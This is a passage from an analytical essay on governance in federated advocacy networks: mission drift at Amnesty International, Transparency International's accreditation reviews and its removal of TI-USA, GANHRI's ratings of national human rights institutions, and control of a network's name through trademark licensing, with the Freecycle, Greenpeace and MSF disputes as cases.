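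The practical lesson for a network is to spend central resources on problems that cross borders and be slower to intervene in purely national ones. All five chapters were well established and in neighbouring countries that tolerated protest, so the lesson may not hold for a new chapter under a hostile government. The study also does not test Wong's whole theory, because every protest in the sample took place under a central agenda. Greenpeace chapters could plan their own protests only within the organisation's international priorities.

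### Why missions drift

Mission drift can begin with how an organisation is funded. In *The NGO Scramble* (2002), Alexander Cooley and James Ron argued that short, renewable contracts push even well-meaning aid organisations to put winning the next contract ahead of their mission. One of their cases was the refugee camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire, after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Militias that had taken part in the genocide controlled much of the aid there. An agency that protested or withdrew could expect a competitor to take over its work, so most had a strong reason to stay and keep quiet.

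The argument applies better to a campaign funded by project grants than to one funded by small gifts. A campaign might add a project because a foundation will pay for it, hire three people to run it, and then look for another grant to keep them. This differs from outright capture because no funder has to give an order. Small donors can have a similar effect. Some Amnesty chapters told the reformers that their fundraising depended on visible work at home, which gives these chapters a financial reason to prefer causes their own public already likes.

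Drift can also start with an organisation's own staff. Robert Michels, a sociologist who studied European socialist parties before the First World War, argued that this had happened to the German Social Democrats. A mass party needed full-time officials, who came to know more than the members and controlled what the members heard. The officials also depended on the party for their living, so they grew wary of anything that might endanger the party. Survival gradually became its real goal, although its speeches still called for revolution.

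Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash questioned in 1966 whether movement organisations inevitably become more conservative in order to survive. They argued that these organisations can also become more radical, split, merge or disappear, depending on what members want and how the public and rival groups behave. Members who can easily leave have some power over officials who want the organisation to last. The wish to survive may therefore change an organisation's mission, but whether it has done so needs to be checked in each case.

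Amnesty shows signs of the pressure to grow. Its chair told the 2007 council that Amnesty would favour "powerful activism over building institutions", yet growth was one of its five strategic goals for 2016 to 2022. In 2022 it spent €131 million on fundraising, about a third of its gross income. Each euro spent raised €2.90, which can fund work to free prisoners as well as salaries. Growth would count as mission drift if Amnesty began choosing its human rights work for the income it brings.

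Chapters with different publics can also pull a mission in several directions. Amnesty International's *Decisions of the 2007 ICM* (2007) deals with cluster bombs, depleted uranium, child prostitution and whether companies were using patents on genetically modified crops against farmers. Each issue has some connection with human rights, but delegates who want support for their own issue have little reason to oppose anyone else's, so the list tends to grow. The chair, Claus Høxbro, told the same meeting that Amnesty could not agree on clear priorities and tried "to do too much".

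### How Amnesty's mission widened

Amnesty began in 1961 by working for prisoners of conscience, people detained for their beliefs or identity who had not used or advocated violence. According to a chronology by Amnesty International (2021), each local group adopted three prisoners from contrasting regions and political systems to show that the movement was impartial.

By 1999 the mandate also covered unfair trials of political prisoners, torture, the death penalty, political killings and disappearances. The Statute still forbade chapters to act on anything outside this list. A chapter that campaigned for better schools would have broken the rules, even if the campaign was popular with its members.

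Amnesty International's council agreed to expand the mandate when it met in Dakar in August 2001. Amnesty International's *International Council Meeting* (2001) quoted Irene Khan, the new Secretary General, as saying that the movement would now oppose all forms of discrimination and could take up rights such as education and health. The amended Statute, as reproduced in Amnesty International (2003), was more cautious. It focused Amnesty's work on grave abuses of a short list of rights, which protected people's bodies and minds from harm, let them hold and express their own beliefs, and shielded them from discrimination. Amnesty would do this work as part of promoting human rights in general.

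Amnesty's 2007 council in Mexico removed the remaining list. Since then its mission has been to prevent and end grave abuses of any right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other international instruments. The widening took at least two amendments, six years apart, although the 2024 working paper describes it as one decision at the start of the century.

Amending the Statute was deliberately difficult. Under the rules before the Dakar meeting, a proposal had to arrive nine months in advance with written support from five chapters and win two-thirds of the votes cast, while ordinary decisions needed a simple majority. Once the mission covered every human right, the movement could take up a contentious issue without amending the Statute. The members who widened the mission in 2007 therefore also lowered the threshold for later changes, whether or not they saw it that way.

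Abortion came up at the same 2007 meeting. Amnesty already had a new policy, which called on governments to decriminalize abortion and provide care for complications. It also supported legal abortion after rape, sexual assault or incest, or where pregnancy threatened a woman's life or gravely threatened her health. The council noted the policy without voting to adopt it, asked for an evaluation, and decided that the movement needed more discussion before going further. The council had received four resolutions on the subject, so chapters evidently still considered the matter open.

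In August 2015 Amnesty International's council met in Dublin and voted on sex work policy. *Resolution 2.3. International Board* asked the Board to adopt a policy that included decriminalisation, but left out any view on whether states should formally recognise sex work as work. It also allowed chapters to comment on the final draft, work on different parts of the policy and move at their own pace. A chapter in a country where the subject was highly controversial would have to accept the position but would not have to make it a priority.

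About 400 delegates from 70 countries attended, and a majority backed the resolution. Amnesty refused to publish the vote count, according to an AFP report in Business Standard, *Amnesty votes to back decriminalising sex trade*. Votes were still weighted in 2015, so the count would have shown whether a few large chapters had carried the decision.

### Drift or a decision to adapt?

NGO Monitor's *Amnesty International*, whose subtitle includes "Lost Vision", says that Amnesty's mandate changes continually and that its positions owe more to ideology than to universal principles. NGO Monitor is an Israeli group that campaigns against what it considers bias in human rights organisations, so it is not a neutral judge. But it also cites Amnesty's own 1991 study of its decision-making, which described members and the Secretariat as caught in "a dance of control and mistrust". That study came ten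 years before Dakar, so the wider mandate cannot have caused the mistrust.

A less partisan version of the criticism concerns focus and reputation. When Amnesty asked a government to free a named person who had harmed nobody, the request was clear, and supporters who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign the same letter. A position on abortion or sex work divides these supporters, and critics of the 2015 vote warned that Amnesty would lose credibility. Høxbro, who chaired the meeting that completed the expansion, had a similar concern about spreading resources too thinly.

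Defenders reply that the members chose this. They also argue that the old list was arbitrary, since a person can die of discrimination in a hospital as well as in a cell. The 1999 Statute already referred to the "indivisibility and interdependence" of human rights. On sex work, Amnesty International USA's *A vote to protect the human rights of sex workers* cited more than two years of research and consultation with hundreds of organisations, and presented the policy as protection for some of the world's most marginalised people.

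The two sides are partly answering different questions. The critics may be right that Amnesty would achieve more with a narrower mandate, which would make the wider one a mistake. Whether it was also mission drift depends on how and why the movement decided on it.

### A test for mission drift

Four questions usually distinguish drift from other changes of mission. Did the organisation decide on the change openly? Did the people entitled to decide do so? Did they give reasons based on the organisation's purpose? Can they reverse the change? A lasting change is drift if the answer to each of the first three questions is no. Reversibility matters because members may discover only later what they have agreed to.

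The Dakar decision passes fairly easily. The proposal had to circulate for months and win the approval of two-thirds of the chapters' representatives, and its supporters could appeal to a declaration that the Statute already named. Reversing the decision would take another two-thirds vote, which in practice would be harder to win than the first because Amnesty has since recruited staff and members who joined for the wider agenda.

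The sex work decision also passes, but it was weak on openness because outsiders could not see how divided the movement was, although everyone knew the vote was taking place. It should be easier to reverse than the Dakar decision, since no part of the Statute depends on it. It is less clear whether the abortion policy passes. By August 2007 the council was discussing a policy already in force, and its decisions do not record which body had approved it. If the executive committee had authority to act between councils and had consulted the chapters, the policy passes. If not, the council's request for an evaluation was a chance to correct the failure, although a majority may find it awkward to withdraw a policy that the movement has announced publicly.

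The question about reasons becomes less useful as a purpose becomes broader, because almost any campaign can claim a link to "all human rights". The members should therefore also ask what the proposed reason would exclude. Suppose a chapter of Safer Roads, the invented campaign, wants to work on traffic noise because it harms people who live near roads. The same reason would justify work on air pollution, housing and perhaps noise from neighbours. If the chapter would not work on any of these, its real reason is probably something else, such as a grant.

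The network's structure determines who is entitled to decide. In a confederation, a chapter's members could probably add traffic noise to its agenda by a vote at their annual meeting. In a federation whose assembly sets common priorities, the same vote might exceed their powers, even if it were sincere and open. The chapter would then have to persuade the assembly or use whatever part of its budget the rules leave free.

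The centre needs the same scrutiny, and it can change direction with less notice because it controls the papers, the staff and much of the timing. Research at Amnesty, which is one of the two activities in its mission along with action, is an example. Between 2013 and 2016 the Secretariat moved many functions from London to regional offices, and Amnesty International's working paper acknowledges that the reorganisation heavily affected research. The approach of the leaders at the time, which the paper sums up as "communications first", also heavily affected it.

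That account doesn't show that members voted to make research less important. They may have approved the regional offices without expecting this result. If so, the first two answers are doubtful even if the reorganisation itself was proper. The third is also doubtful, because a movement whose influence depends on accurate findings can't easily justify putting publicity ahead of them. The change was at least partly reversible. A 2019 decision by the movement led to an assessment of research capacity in 2020 and a plan in 2021 to rebuild it, but a 2023 review of Amnesty's work on Ukraine still found problems with performance and with who was responsible for what.

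## Admitting chapters and reviewing them

A chapter that has let its standards slip or drifted from its purpose is unlikely to report itself. Transparency International, an anti-corruption movement with more than 100 national chapters and a secretariat in Berlin, therefore reviews each full chapter every three years and decides whether the chapter can remain a member.

### How Transparency International accredits a chapter

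Under Transparency International's *Accreditation Policy*, new organisations join first as a chapter in formation and become a full chapter when they meet a common set of standards. Transparency International Ukraine says it joined in 2012 and gained full accreditation in 2014. Where there is no chapter, the movement can work with a national partner, which supports its goals without being a member. This lets the centre get to know a group before admitting it.

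Every three years, the Secretariat and a Membership Accreditation Committee review each chapter. The committee makes a recommendation, and the international board decides. If the board decides against a chapter, the chapter can ask for reconsideration. A panel then examines the case and advises the board, which decides again. If the decision stands, the chapter loses its membership and its licence to use the name.

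The chapters choose many of the people who judge them. According to Transparency International's *Board of Directors*, accredited chapters elect the board at their annual meeting, and its current chair, François Valérian, used to chair the accreditation committee. The same meeting elects some of that committee's members. Transparency International's *Board Committees* listed five members, three of them elected by the chapters, and Transparency International has also reported the election of Christina Margaryan, who works for the Armenian chapter. Competition for these posts can be limited, as in November 2025, when five candidates stood for four board seats (Transparency International, 2025).

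Colleagues from other chapters know how hard it is to raise money for anti-corruption work in a small country, so a chapter may accept criticism from them that it would resent from head office. They also have a reason to be lenient, because their own chapters come up for review within three years.

Two cases show some of what reviewers look at. To keep its status in October 2024, the Ukrainian chapter had to show that it had actively fought corruption, elected its board by the approved procedure, and had internal policies. A reviewer can confirm most of that from documents. The Croatian chapter lost its accreditation in 2016. The reasons, as quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Transparency International Strips United States Affiliate of Accreditation*, were that it had little contact with other advocacy organisations in Croatia, had raised too little money, and did work of unsatisfactory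 quality and impact.

So the reviewers do judge the work itself, at least when a chapter is in trouble. But the quoted reasons include no measure of quality or impact, and neither account mentions anyone checking a report's sources or asking lawmakers whether the chapter had influenced them.

The interval between reviews also limits what they can deter. In the Safer Roads example, a chapter whose membership was worth €300,000 would take care if the yearly chance of detection was 20%. If nothing else would expose neglect, a review every three years needs a 60% chance of detecting it to average 20% a year, and a review every five years needs to detect it every time.

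### The American chapter

TI-USA began in 1993, and two of its founders, Fritz Heimann and Michael Hershman, had also helped found the international movement. In the chapter's 2016 review, the accreditation committee studied its activities, accomplishments and plans and recommended that it keep its accreditation. The board rejected that recommendation on 27 November. A reconsideration panel gave its recommendation on 2 January 2017, and on 10 January the board confirmed that the chapter had lost its accreditation.

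The public knows about the committee's support because TI-USA (2017) disclosed it in a statement of 23 January. Transparency International's announcement gave the dates of all three later steps but omitted the committee's view and the panel's recommendation.

Both organisations cited "differences in philosophies, strategies, and priorities", wording that Transparency International attributed to its former chapter. TI-USA said it had decided to pursue its mission independently, although the board had already removed it. In their statements, neither organisation accused anyone of poor work or misconduct. The board did not need to find any, because the review is also meant to confirm that both sides still want to work together, in addition to checking a chapter against the movement's mission and values.

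Corporate Crime Reporter, a newsletter on business wrongdoing, offered a blunter explanation from outside the movement, writing that many Americans had come to see TI-USA as a corporate front group. The chapter's budget was about $1 million a year. Bechtel, Deloitte, Google and Pfizer had each given $50,000 or more, and ExxonMobil, Lockheed Martin and other large companies had given smaller sums. Several board members were lawyers at firms that defend companies against charges of foreign bribery. In 2016 the chapter gave its annual corporate leadership award to Bechtel, whose general counsel sat on the chapter's board.

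Sarah Chayes, who wrote a book on corruption and global security, had told the newsletter in 2015 that the chapter focused on poor countries and neglected what she called "legalized bribery" in American politics. She thought it should have pressed for the prosecution of bankers after the 2008 financial crisis.

The donations and the board members' employers show whom the chapter was close to, but capture is only an allegation, and the newsletter named no decision that a donor had dictated. TI-USA's record includes some evidence against capture. Between 2014 and 2016, while ExxonMobil was a donor, the chapter wrote to the American financial regulator three times in favour of strong transparency rules for oil, gas and mining. It also pressed the Treasury to stop people laundering money through anonymous property purchases in the United States. But the chapter chose these examples itself, in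 a statement defending its record, and a funder's influence can also lead an organisation not to start certain campaigns.

Corporate money alone can't have been the objection either. Siemens, which had pleaded guilty to bribery charges in 2008, gave $3 million to Transparency International itself in 2014, according to Corporate Crime Reporter.

The two explanations may partly describe the same disagreement. In the chapter's statement, Heimann and Hershman defended coalitions with "responsible business organizations" and called the private sector indispensable to an economy free of corruption. A board that wanted more distance from companies could have seen this as a difference of philosophy, and a critic as capture. Without the board's reasons, outsiders can't tell how much this disagreement mattered.

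The chapter lost the name and continued as the Coalition for Integrity, which makes it a splinter. About a year later, Corporate Crime Reporter's *Transparency International USA Morphs Into Coalition for Integrity* listed its donors again. Eleven of the seventeen companies named in the first article were still giving, and a critic quoted in the second put the budget at about $1 million, much as before. This fits the earlier argument that expulsion is a weak threat against a chapter whose donors will keep funding it under a new name.

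The movement suffered as well. It had no presence in the United States until 2020, when it opened its own office there. In April 2022 the office became an independent "national contact", which Transparency International U.S.'s *Leading Global Anti-Corruption Organization Moves to Strengthen U.S. Presence* (2022) described as a step towards becoming an official chapter. By then the movement had gone more than five years without a full chapter in the country, whose importance to global finance its chief executive stressed in the same announcement.

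### How human rights commissions rate one another

Peer review also exists among state bodies, a group that includes AI safety institutes. A national human rights institution is a public body, usually a commission or an ombudsman, that a state creates by law to protect rights, including against the state. The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) rates these institutions against the Paris Principles, standards that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1993. The principles deal largely with independence, including how a government appoints an institution's members, whether they reflect the country's social groups, and whether the institution has enough money and staff of its own.

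An A means that an institution complies fully, and a B that it complies partially. A Sub-Committee on Accreditation, made up of one A-rated institution from each regional network, decides the ratings and reviews members every five years, according to *GANHRI's Ratings for India*, a guide by Shankar IAS Parliament for candidates for the Indian civil service. A downgraded institution loses its vote and its right to hold office in GANHRI, but it can still attend meetings.

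GANHRI's committee can open a special review at any time under article 16.2 of the GANHRI statute, without waiting for the next five-yearly review. It did so for Russia and Myanmar in early 2023, according to GANHRI (2023). South Korea's commission passed its periodic review in October 2021, and on a fixed timetable its next would have come in about 2026. In March 2025 the committee decided to review it again after civil society groups raised concerns, according to Asia Pacific Forum's *Asia Pacific NHRIs reviewed at latest SCA session*. The commission's answer, due that June, had to address its response to the president's proclamation of martial law, as Asia Business Daily reported.

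A downgrade takes at least a year. After the committee recommends one, the institution keeps its A status for twelve months while it tries to show that it complies. It can also challenge the recommendation before GANHRI's Bureau.

GANHRI's *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2024) gives the history of each institution's reviews. On 20 November 2024, 91 institutions had an A and 27 had a B. For these 118, the chart records 24 recommendations to lower an A to a B. Three were still pending, on Burundi, Egypt and Iraq. Of the other 21, twelve ended in a B and nine in a renewed A. The chart doesn't show whether the institutions that kept their A reformed in time or did just enough to satisfy the committee. Nepal's commission has twice kept its A after such a recommendation.

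Downgrades are also reversible. Five of the twelve institutions that dropped to a B later regained their A. Honduras's took eight years and Sri Lanka's took less than two. Burundi's also regained its A, but by 2024 the committee was recommending that it be downgraded again.

The chart also shows two weaknesses. First, the committee can be slow to decide. It put off its decision on Egypt's council seven times between 2011 and 2017, and the council kept its A throughout. Second, the committee gives much less attention to institutions with a B. Eleven of the 27 had gone more than ten years without a review, so a B is a poor guide to what an institution is like today. The committee also does little to push these institutions towards an A unless they want one.

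### India's long review

The committee first raised concerns about India's National Human Rights Commission in 2011 and raised them again in 2016, 2017, 2023 and 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *GANHRI Members Should Sustain Pressure for Reforms* (2026), a joint statement by ten organisations and networks. The committee deferred its decision three times before recommending B status in March 2025.

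GANHRI's main objection was that police officers carry out the commission's investigations. Indian law requires the central government to supply the commission with these officers, and some of the complaints they investigate are against the police. The commission replied that it took only officers with exceptional records. It had also drafted a regulation that would let it choose other investigators. GANHRI acknowledged the draft but did not count it, partly because it arrived after the deadline, and noted that the law had not changed.

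Appointments were another problem. According to ISHR's *India's national human rights institution is failing its responsibilities* (2026), two seats on the commission had been empty, one since 2018 and the other since 2021, and the government had extended the term of the Secretary-General, a former civil servant, three times.

The commission challenged the recommendation and called it unjustifiable and arbitrary in a reply quoted in The Wire's *NHRC India's Downgrade in Geneva Will Be a Humiliation*. The institutions of Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe supported the challenge, according to Human Rights Watch's *GANHRI Bureau Must Uphold SCA's Downgrade Recommendation for the NHRCI* (2025). The Bureau rejected it in December 2025 even though the commission's chairperson is a Bureau member, which is some evidence that members can rule against a fellow member's institution. GANHRI then moved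 the final review from spring 2026 to November, which gave the commission about twenty months instead of twelve.

In the meantime, the chairperson proposed overhauling the Paris Principles and moving accreditation from GANHRI to another body. Institutions under review often criticize the standard, sometimes rightly, but the middle of their own review is a bad time to change it.

The recommendation has carried weight in India. Ujjal Bhuyan, a judge of the Supreme Court, cited it in a lecture on killings by the police on 4 December 2026 (Joshi, 2026, *Justice Ujjal Bhuyan flags recommendation of international body to downgrade NHRC*). He said that GANHRI had accepted the recommendation, but did not make clear whether he meant the failed challenge or a decision in November. He also treated it as a verdict of the United Nations, although GANHRI is an association of national institutions. Much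 of the pressure from a rating seems to come from this perceived United Nations authority, which a campaign's accreditation committee does not have.

A rating can also help the institution under review. The Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission warned in 2023 that budget cuts had put its A status at risk. The British government has since committed to giving the commission the resources it needs, according to the commission's *Human Rights Commission Welcomes 'A' Status Accreditation*. The commission did not credit its warning for the commitment, and an independent review was also pressing the government at the time. Still, the head of a public body has a stronger case for funding if cuts would lose the country its A status.

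### The accountants' version

The International Federation of Accountants relies more on self-reporting. Its members, mostly national institutes of accountants, must each work towards seven Statements of Membership Obligations, which cover matters such as education, ethics and the discipline of accountants who break the rules. Each institute reports what it has done and sets out a plan for the rest. The federation's staff review the plan, and the federation publishes it.

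Two features would be useful to campaigns. The federation checks whether a country has a working system for inspecting audits, rather than inspecting them itself. The centre of a campaign could similarly ask a chapter to show how it checks its reports, which is easier than checking every report again. The obligations also allow for the limits of an institute's power. Where a government regulator controls a matter, the institute has to use its best endeavours to have the standard adopted. GANHRI makes less allowance for this. India's commission can lose its A status over a law that only parliament can amend, although the committee asked it to "advocate for amendments".

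| | Transparency International | GANHRI | Accountants' federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A committee advises and the board decides; the chapters elect the board and part of the committee | A committee of A-rated institutions; the Bureau hears challenges | Federation staff review reports; its governing bodies decide on membership |
| What it publishes | The outcome, with brief reasons at most in the American case | Reasons for each institution and its full history | Members' own plans and reports |
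| How often it refuses the top status | Removed Croatia in 2016 and the United States in 2017 | 27 of 118 institutions had a B in 2024 | Keeps some bodies at a lower, associate grade |
| What refusal costs | Membership, name and logo | Vote and office, but not membership | Standing as a full member |

GANHRI's figure overstates how often it penalizes institutions. The chart records an earlier A for only seven of the 27 institutions with a B, so most of them started with a B. Transparency International's two removals, however, understate how many of its chapters fail, because its policy also lets struggling chapters withdraw voluntarily.

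Even so, the difference in penalties probably affects how readily each network uses them. Transparency International had to choose between keeping its American chapter and having none. GANHRI can downgrade an institution without excluding it, so the other members can keep pressing it to reform. A downgrade is a weaker deterrent in principle, but a centre is more likely to use a penalty that doesn't lose it a country. GANHRI's grace period reduces this advantage, because an institution that expects four deferrals and an appeal has little reason to hurry.

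### Do reviews check only paperwork?

India's human rights commission and its critics each accuse the other side of caring about appearances. The commission's chairperson has suggested that the Paris Principles concentrate on "cosmetic" matters such as formal structures and public statements. Front Line Defenders' *Joint Submission to GANHRI Regarding Review of the Accreditation Status* (2026) described the commission's recent improvements as "cosmetic". The submission accepted that the commission was opening more cases on its own initiative, but pointed out that its redesigned website no longer gave clear figures for deaths in custody.

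The chairperson has a point about the method. GANHRI objects to police investigators without citing any case that an officer mishandled. It objects to the arrangement itself, in which the government sends the investigators and some of the complaints are about the police. This shortcut is defensible because a committee of foreign colleagues can't reopen police files in India, and people who are afraid of the police may never bring a complaint to a police officer, so there would be no file to reopen. The subject is also too serious to wait for proof. Bhuyan cited the commission's own count of 192 deaths in 2025 in "encounters", or shootings by police in what they describe as confrontations.

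But a commission with civilian investigators could be just as timid, because a good structure does not guarantee good work. The NHRC's records are more direct evidence of how it works. Factly's *In About 90% Cases Registered by NHRC, the 'Nature of Incident'* reported that the commission had classed the incident as "Others" in about 90% of the cases it registered. A reviewer who opened the register would notice this within an hour, but it would not show up in the law or a list of staff.

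The same objection applies less strongly to Transparency International's reviews. Board elections and written policies are weak evidence of whether a chapter's research is accurate, but both matter. A chapter that has stopped holding proper elections has lost its best protection against capture, and its members can no longer decide openly on a change of purpose. Periodic review is good at catching such faults, which last for years and leave documents behind, but bad at catching a single false report, a donor's private influence or a sudden crisis. It can also miss slow drift if each set of reviewers compares the chapter with its condition three years earlier and finds only a small change.

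Reviewers could check the quality of research more directly by reading a random sample of it. Suppose Safer Roads reviews a chapter that has published 30 reports in three years, three of them with serious errors. If an outside statistician checks three reports chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the bad ones is about 28%. If the statistician checks ten, the chance is about 72%. Both figures assume that the statistician will recognise any error in the reports checked, which is reasonable for a double count of deaths but not for a report whose main fault is that it is too timid. The selection also has to be random, because a chapter that picks its own samples will send its best work.

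In the American case, the committee had already examined TI-USA's work and was satisfied, so more sampling would not have settled the matter. The board removed the chapter because it disagreed with the chapter about how to fight corruption. A board may be entitled to do that, since a movement whose chapters pursue opposite strategies will confuse the governments it lobbies. But Transparency International's policy commits it to protecting the "diversity and richness of opinions and actions" among its members. If the board had published the committee's advice and its reasons for rejecting it, other chapters that worked closely with companies could have judged whether their accreditation was at risk.

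## Control of the name

When Transparency International removed its American chapter, the chapter gave up the name and became the Coalition for Integrity. A network can't count on every expelled chapter to do the same. An expelled chapter keeps its staff, bank account and list of supporters, and if it also keeps the old name, most of the public will never learn that it has left the network. To stop the chapter from using the name, the centre needs a right to it that a court in the chapter's country will enforce.

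### What a name licence contains

A network's legal right to its name is usually a trademark, which lets the owner of a name or logo stop others from using it for similar goods or services. Trademarks are territorial, so a Swiss registration has no force in Brazil. A network with chapters in forty countries needs protection in all forty, although some filings cover several countries at once. In the United States an organisation can acquire trademark rights simply by using a name, while many other countries generally favour whoever registers it first.

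If the centre has no rights to the name in a chapter's country, the chapter doesn't need a licence to use it, and withdrawing one changes very little. The chapter may even own the name, perhaps because its staff once registered it to stop a local impostor. A written promise to stop using the name after leaving the network would still help the centre, but it binds only the organisation that made it, not a faction that breaks away and sets up a new one.

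The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) deals with most of these risks in a standard contract for its national committees. Under IUCN's *License Agreement* (2008), a committee gets the exclusive right to use the name in its country for its own programme, and can't pass that right to anyone else. It must add the words "National Committee" and the country's name to the IUCN name. It promises never to register the name, use a close imitation of it or challenge IUCN's ownership. Any goodwill the committee builds up under the name belongs to IUCN.

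The licence runs until the end of IUCN's next world congress, and IUCN renews it if the committee has kept to the terms. IUCN can also end it at any time, without giving a reason, on 60 days' written notice. The committee must then stop using the name and hand over or destroy everything that carries it, from letterhead to websites. A committee that objects can go to arbitration, but the arbitrators would sit at IUCN's headquarters and apply the same contract, including its termination clause.

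The clause headed "Quality" is mostly about colours. The letters "IUCN" must be black or one of two blues, usually on a light background, with no boxes or circles nearby. Committees must send headquarters samples of documents that use the name, and IUCN can order them to withdraw any that fall short. A committee could satisfy this clause while publishing false claims about endangered species, though it might then break a different clause, which requires its activities to comply with IUCN's statutes and regulations.

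Greenpeace also licenses its name by territory. According to Greenpeace's *How we're structured*, the network has 25 national and regional organisations in more than 55 countries. Greenpeace International, the Dutch foundation that serves as its centre, protects the trademark and monitors how each organisation performs. In the United States, the centre can lose its trademark if it doesn't do this kind of monitoring.

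### How an owner can lose a name by neglecting it

American courts expect a trademark's owner to supervise its licensees. A name helps the public only if people know what to expect from it, and they can't if the owner lets anyone use it for work of any quality. An owner who licenses a name without supervision, which lawyers call naked licensing, can lose the right to stop others from using it.

*FreecycleSunnyvale v. The Freecycle Network* (Callahan, 2010), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this doctrine to a network of volunteers. Deron Beal founded The Freecycle Network in Arizona in March 2003 to help people give unwanted things to strangers instead of throwing them away. Volunteers ran the local groups through services such as Yahoo Groups. Lisanne Abraham started one in Sunnyvale, California, that October without the network's knowledge, and emailed Beal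 the same day to ask for a logo. He replied that she could take one from the website, as long as she didn't use it "for commercial purposes". They didn't write to each other about the name again until the network tried to take it back.

In November 2005 the network ordered the Sunnyvale group to stop using the name and logo. The reason is unclear from the court papers. Yahoo closed the group on 21 November at the network's request, less than three weeks after the first demand. Two months later the group sued, asking for a ruling that it had not infringed the network's trademarks.

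The network could have defeated the charge of naked licensing by showing that a contract gave it the right to inspect and supervise the group, that it had supervised the group without a contract, or that the two had worked together so closely that it could reasonably trust the group's own standards.

The network admitted that it had no express contract. Callahan reasoned that even if Beal's email amounted to an implied contract, it gave the network no right to inspect the group or to end the licence if Abraham used the logo commercially.

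The network cited several rules as evidence that it had supervised its groups in practice. In January 2004 the volunteer moderators had voted that everything on offer must be free, legal and suitable for all ages, but they kept arguing about what that meant, and each group applied it differently. Groups could rewrite the network's etiquette guidelines, as Abraham had done. The ban on commercial use was unrelated to how well a group served its users. The network also cited its "Freecycle Ethos", under which local moderators enforced the rules as they thought best. Callahan answered that a policy of local variation, by definition, does not keep groups consistent.

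The argument from trust also failed. Courts in earlier cases had accepted that such trust existed between firms that had worked closely for eight years and between siblings who had done business together for seventeen years, but Beal and Abraham had only exchanged a few emails and spoken once by phone.

The network then argued that courts should be more lenient towards loosely organised nonprofits that share a goal. Callahan did not decide whether they should. She noted that the nonprofit in the case the network relied on had monitored its licensees, so even a lenient standard would not have saved an organisation that had no actual controls. She also left open how little supervision would be enough for a harmless service whose users expect local differences. The network's attempt to enforce its trademarks against one local group had led to a 2008 ruling that it had abandoned them, and the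 court upheld that ruling in November 2010.

Freecycle's "ethos" is close to what many federated networks would call respect for local autonomy. A network can keep that autonomy and still satisfy an American court that it controls its name, but it probably needs a few standards that apply everywhere, a written right to check them and some evidence that the checks take place. Regular accreditation reviews would provide much of that evidence. Rules about shades of blue would add little because, like Freecycle's ban on commercial use, they don't concern the quality of a chapter's work.

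### Vancouver against San Francisco

In 1973, anyone who supported Greenpeace's cause could use its name without asking the founders in Vancouver, according to the historian Zelko in *From Social Movement to Environmental Behemoth*. The founders were happy with this because the name spread with little effort on their part, but nobody supervised how it was used. That year, a London group that meant to invade the French tourist office in protest at nuclear tests went next door by mistake and leafleted two airlines.

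Money mattered more than mistakes like this. After Greenpeace's first voyage against whalers made it famous in 1975, the Vancouver group opened a San Francisco office that it meant to control. The office became the richest in the movement. Weyler (2007) recalls in *Waves of Compassion* that by 1979 the various groups were raising more than $12 million, and that rivalries and outright frauds were dividing them. Weyler was a director of the Vancouver foundation at the time.

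Patrick Moore, president of the Greenpeace organization in Vancouver, drafted a contract that set out what each branch owed Vancouver in return for using the name. From mid-1978 every new branch had to sign it. San Francisco refused, which encouraged smaller American groups to refuse as well. Vancouver spent more than a year trying to persuade San Francisco, then sued it in May 1979.

David McTaggart, who had set up Greenpeace offices in Paris, London and Amsterdam, expected Vancouver to move against the European groups next. He flew to San Francisco and persuaded the board, which had been ready to give in, to fight. Then he went to Vancouver and warned Bob Hunter, a former president, that San Francisco would fight for as long as necessary, without mentioning his own part in that decision. Vancouver was deep in debt, so he proposed that it drop the lawsuit and give up its rights to the name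 outside Canada, and that a new Greenpeace International pay Vancouver's debts. The parties signed an agreement on 14 October 1979. At a meeting in Amsterdam the following month, the national groups gave up their rights to the name in exchange for votes on an international council, and McTaggart became its first chairman.

Weyler remembers McTaggart mainly as the man who brought the quarrelling groups together. Zelko, who interviewed most of the main figures and read the minutes, shows that McTaggart had also prolonged the dispute he later settled. Both agree on the main terms of the settlement.

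It isn't clear that Vancouver would have won. San Francisco's board doubted its own chances, and McTaggart thought Vancouver would probably succeed. But Vancouver had let anybody use the name for years and offered no contract until 1978, which would have been a serious weakness under the test that Freecycle later failed. Its best answer would have been that it had set up the San Francisco office itself and had always intended to run it.

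The settlement offered votes in exchange for the name, which gave each group a reason to accept common ownership. An American court might have confirmed Vancouver's rights in the United States, but it could not have made the European offices cooperate. Zelko thinks the movement lost some of the grassroots democracy that many founders had wanted, because the new organisation was centralised and hierarchical. He also thinks a small, loose Greenpeace could never have run campaigns in remote parts of the world.

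### Two associations of doctors

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which sends doctors to wars and disasters, had no such bargain when its two oldest chapters quarrelled. The French chapter dates from 1971 and the Belgian one from 1980, according to Falisse, in *Médecins sans frontières Belgique, genèse d’une ONG atypique, 1980-1987*. The Belgians had been working under the name for three years when, according to a chronology by MSF (2022), the French chapter registered "MSF International" and "MSF Europe" as trademarks in Geneva in 1983. The French chapter also changed its statutes so that it could create an international structure.

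The quarrel was about politics. In May 1984 the French chapter's members voted for a research centre, and its leaders then set up a foundation called Liberté Sans Frontières. They used it to attack the common left-wing view that the West was to blame for poverty in the Third World. On 20 January 1985 the Belgian board refused to support the foundation, which many Belgians considered too political for a medical charity. Later that year the French chapter sued to stop the Belgians from calling themselves Médecins Sans Frontières, and lost.

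Starting the movement did not give the French chapter ownership of its name in Belgium. The French registered their two trademarks after the Belgian chapter had begun work, and neither trademark was the plain name that both chapters used. If the registrations were purely Swiss, they had no force in Belgium. No international body had authority over both chapters, so the lawsuit was between two national associations. When it failed, the French had to keep sharing the name with colleagues they had publicly tried to stop from using it.

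A network will find it much easier to get a group to sign an agreement before the group first uses the name, when the group still needs the name more than the network needs the group. The San Francisco office had existed for about three years when Vancouver asked it to sign a contract. The Belgian doctors had used their name for five years before the lawsuit, and the Sunnyvale group had used its own for two years before the first demand. By then each had its own supporters and little reason to accept new conditions.

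### Movements that let anyone use the name

Some movements reject licences on principle. Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement that began in Britain in 2018 and uses civil disobedience, lets "any person or group" act in its name if the action fits its principles and values, according to its international website. Its UK branch calls this a "Self-Organising System".

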